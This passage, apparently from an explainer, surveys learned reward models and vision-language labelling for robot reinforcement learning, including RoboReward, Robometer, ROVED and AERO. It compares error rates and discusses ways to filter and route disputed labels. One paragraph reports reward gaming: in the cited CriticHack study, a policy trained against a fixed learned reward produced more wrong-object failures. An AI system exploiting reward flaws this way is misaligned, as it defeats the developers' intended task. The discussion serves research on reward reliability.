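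Like the team's benchmark, the training set includes failures made by changing the instructions of successful videos or cutting the videos short. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". A vision-language model rejected scores that didn't fit the video. Training without these manufactured failures raised the mean absolute error of the smaller RoboReward model from 0.845 to 1.450, which is worse than the 1.2 of the constant guess mentioned earlier.

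The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro. Errors differed greatly between robots. On recordings of one two-armed robot, the larger RoboReward model's error was 1.394.

Lee and colleagues also used it to fine-tune a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
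| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before fine-tuning) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, while the gap between 10% and 50% probably isn't. The person only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, but these labels were at least as good as a specialised model's five-point scores.

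In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures that nobody had scored. For a successful video, the target was a progress value that rose steadily to 1. A failed video had no such target, because progress may have gone up and down, so they paired it with a success at the same task and trained the model to prefer the success. Other pairs contrasted a correct video with one of a different task, or with a copy that ran partly backwards. None of these comparisons needed new human answers.

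Adding comparisons to the training made the model much better at ranking recordings from new scenes. With training on progress alone, its final scores had a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed videos raised it to 0.64, while RoboReward's smaller model got 0.50. On a real arm, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

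### What current models miss

In a November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues (a different Liang) found final scores more reliable than frame-by-frame ones. They also report that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models, gave its highest score to the most complete of several attempts at the same task at least three quarters of the time. A random choice would have picked that attempt less than half the time.

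For changes within an attempt, the survey's question was whether progress had risen or fallen from one second to the next. General models received either two frames at a time or the whole sequence.

| Model | Input | Share of real falls detected | Share of reported falls that were real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two frames | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Two frames | 33% | 26% |
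| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 24% | 70% |
| Robometer 4B | Video | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | Video | 4% | 21% |

The published accuracies imply that about one change in ten was a fall. A program that always answered "progress" would be right about 90% of the time, more often than GPT-6.1 Sol with two frames (86.5%). Much as in the example above, overall accuracy looks good, but the mistakes are in the cases that matter.

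The mistakes also follow a pattern. General models noticed a dropped object fairly often, but when the robot put an object in the wrong place, they reported a decline in progress hardly more often than elsewhere. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check the instruction. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most models that compared two frames still reported progress.

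*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. With several tries, at least one answer was nearly always correct, but the models were substantially inconsistent across tries and across small variations of a question. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped little.

### Repeated answers and filters

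Asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps if its mistakes vary from one try to the next. If each answer about a hard image has an independent 40% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong 15% of the time. Even with 25 queries, the label is still less reliable than the model's average answer.

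If the model misreads the same 40% of hard images every time, 25 answers are no better than one. Systematic mistakes like these also harm training more than random ones, which partly cancel when a reward model fits many labels. The reward model can learn a consistent mistake as a pattern. If every wrong placement is labeled as progress, it will learn to reward wrong placements, and the agent may learn to produce them. The survey cites the CriticHack study, in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward could raise both the success rate and the number of failures with the wrong object.

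A cheaper way to use repetition is to ask twice and keep only the labels that agree. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) double-checks answers from the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini in two rounds. In the example with independent mistakes, two answers about an easy image agree 95% of the time, and almost none of the agreed labels are wrong. Two answers about a hard image agree only 52% of the time, and 31% of those agreed labels are still wrong. The filter therefore reduces label errors mainly by discarding hard images, which the reward model most needs to learn about. Discarding every pair with "no discernible difference" has a similar effect.

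People can't always answer the discarded pairs either, so handing those pairs to a person doesn't always help. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement often looked identical to people. In that work, people could skip such pairs, and more of the queries were chosen at random. It is best to ask people about images that are hard for the model and easy for people. There are evidently many of these, since *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 such visual questions, on which models showed consistent weaknesses.

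### Sending disputed pairs to a person

Two related systems split queries between an inexpensive model and a more reliable teacher. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefVLM, and *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extended it into ROVED.

The faster model in both is an embedding model, which turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. For each clip, it adds up the similarity between each frame and the task description, then labels the clip with the higher total as better. This takes under 0.009 seconds. A large vision-language model takes about five seconds, no faster than Christiano and colleagues' human raters. At that speed, 20,000 comparisons would take 28 hours if run one after another.

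ROVED checks each label against the current reward model to determine how to handle it. The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the label.

- If the loss is below a lower threshold, ROVED keeps the label.
- If the loss is above 6.9, which means that P is below 0.1%, ROVED reverses the label.
- If the loss is in between, the pair can go to the teacher.

The lower threshold is

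−ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs,

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels that passed the filter at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the threshold starts at 2.44 and falls to 1.44. ROVED then keeps a label at first if P is above 9%, and later only if it is above 24%.

This rule selects queries where the reward model disagrees with the embedding model, not those where the reward model is uncertain. If the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.69, and in this example ROVED accepts the embedding model's label. ROVED asks the teacher only when the reward model gives that label a probability well below 50%.

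The teacher answers 250 questions at the start. After that, ROVED draws 128 pairs every 3,000 steps and sends at most 32 of them (25%) to the teacher until the budget runs out. PrefVLM's limit was 5%. The teacher's answers also train two small layers on top of the embedding model, which improves the model's labels. Without these layers, the success rate rose at first and then dropped.

On eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with five runs each, ROVED generally matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the teacher. On the drawer-opening task, it needed 80% fewer. When the embedding model had already adapted to a related task, 2,500 answers gave results as good as 25,000 in the best case. Each reward model trained on 30,000 labels in total, so in that case the teacher supplied about 8% of them. ROVED also works when the teacher is a large vision-language model. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it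 needed half as many queries as RL-VLM-F for similar or better results.

It's less clear how much of this comes from choosing the right pairs. ROVED did worse when it sent random pairs to the teacher, but it could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of answers. That version also left out the filter for bad labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better questions from the effect of cleaner training data. The reward model in these tests received measurements, and only the embedding model used images.

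In the PrefVLM experiments, filtering the embedding model's labels without any human answers made the errors worse. This makes sense because a reward model that has learned a systematic mistake has a high loss on the labels that contradict it. The filter may then drop or reverse correct labels and keep wrong ones.

Even with a teacher, ROVED won't select queries on which the embedding model and the reward model make the same mistake, so some random queries are useful here too. Random queries can also be used to estimate how often the model is wrong. With 200 random checks and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If hard images make up a fifth of the pool, only about 40 of those checks would be on hard images, so the error rate there would be much less certain.

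### Routing by ensemble disagreement

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, test routing more cleanly, though on text. Their system trains a language model on comparisons between its own responses. For each prompt it generates 20 responses, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best one. The score is the vote entropy,

VE = −Σ p_j ln p_j,

where p_j is the share of votes for response j. Five models that all pick the same response give 0, a 4–1 split gives 0.50, a 3–2 split gives 0.67, and a 2–2–1 split gives 1.05.

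AERO sets its threshold afresh for each batch, at the point that maximises

w₀w₁(u₀ − u₁)²,

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts below and above the threshold and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. If six prompts score 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.67 and 1.05, the best split is after the third, so three prompts go to the teacher. For the other three, AERO picks the pair of responses whose order the ensemble is most confident about and labels it with the ensemble's own prediction. It drops pairs on which the individual models are themselves close to 50/50, since those are probably ties.

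Over full training runs, AERO used 43% to 49% as many teacher labels as a standard method that labels every prompt. On an outside benchmark, its responses won more often than the standard method's for all three language models tested. Compared with SEA, the closest earlier method, AERO used about a third fewer labels and did clearly better with one language model and about equally well with the other two.

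The random control is the most useful part of the AERO experiment for query selection. It sent the same share of prompts to the teacher but chose them at random, with everything else unchanged. AERO had a higher average win rate at every shared budget and did better overall in all three paired runs. Three runs are few, but the comparison isolates the effect of query choice, which ROVED's test doesn't.

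An ensemble can vote on clips as easily as on responses, so the vote would carry over to images with little change. Getting 20 alternatives from the same starting point is harder for a robot, which would need a simulator or a learned dynamics model. Without either, the ensemble would have to vote on ordinary pairs of clips.

The labels AERO takes from its reward ensemble are less useful for learning a reward. AERO uses them only to train the policy, because training the ensemble on them would reinforce its mistakes. They also add nothing new for an agent that already trains on the ensemble's predicted reward. A vision-language model's labels add outside information, but they need to be checked before being used to train the reward model.

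The threshold would also need a limit when used with people, because it divides every batch into a high and a low group. A batch of easy clips therefore still produces questions, and a batch of hard ones still leaves some clips to the automatic labels. AERO's teacher was also a fixed reward model that gave consistent answers. With camera images, some of the clips the ensemble disagrees on would look the same to a person too, so the savings would probably be smaller.
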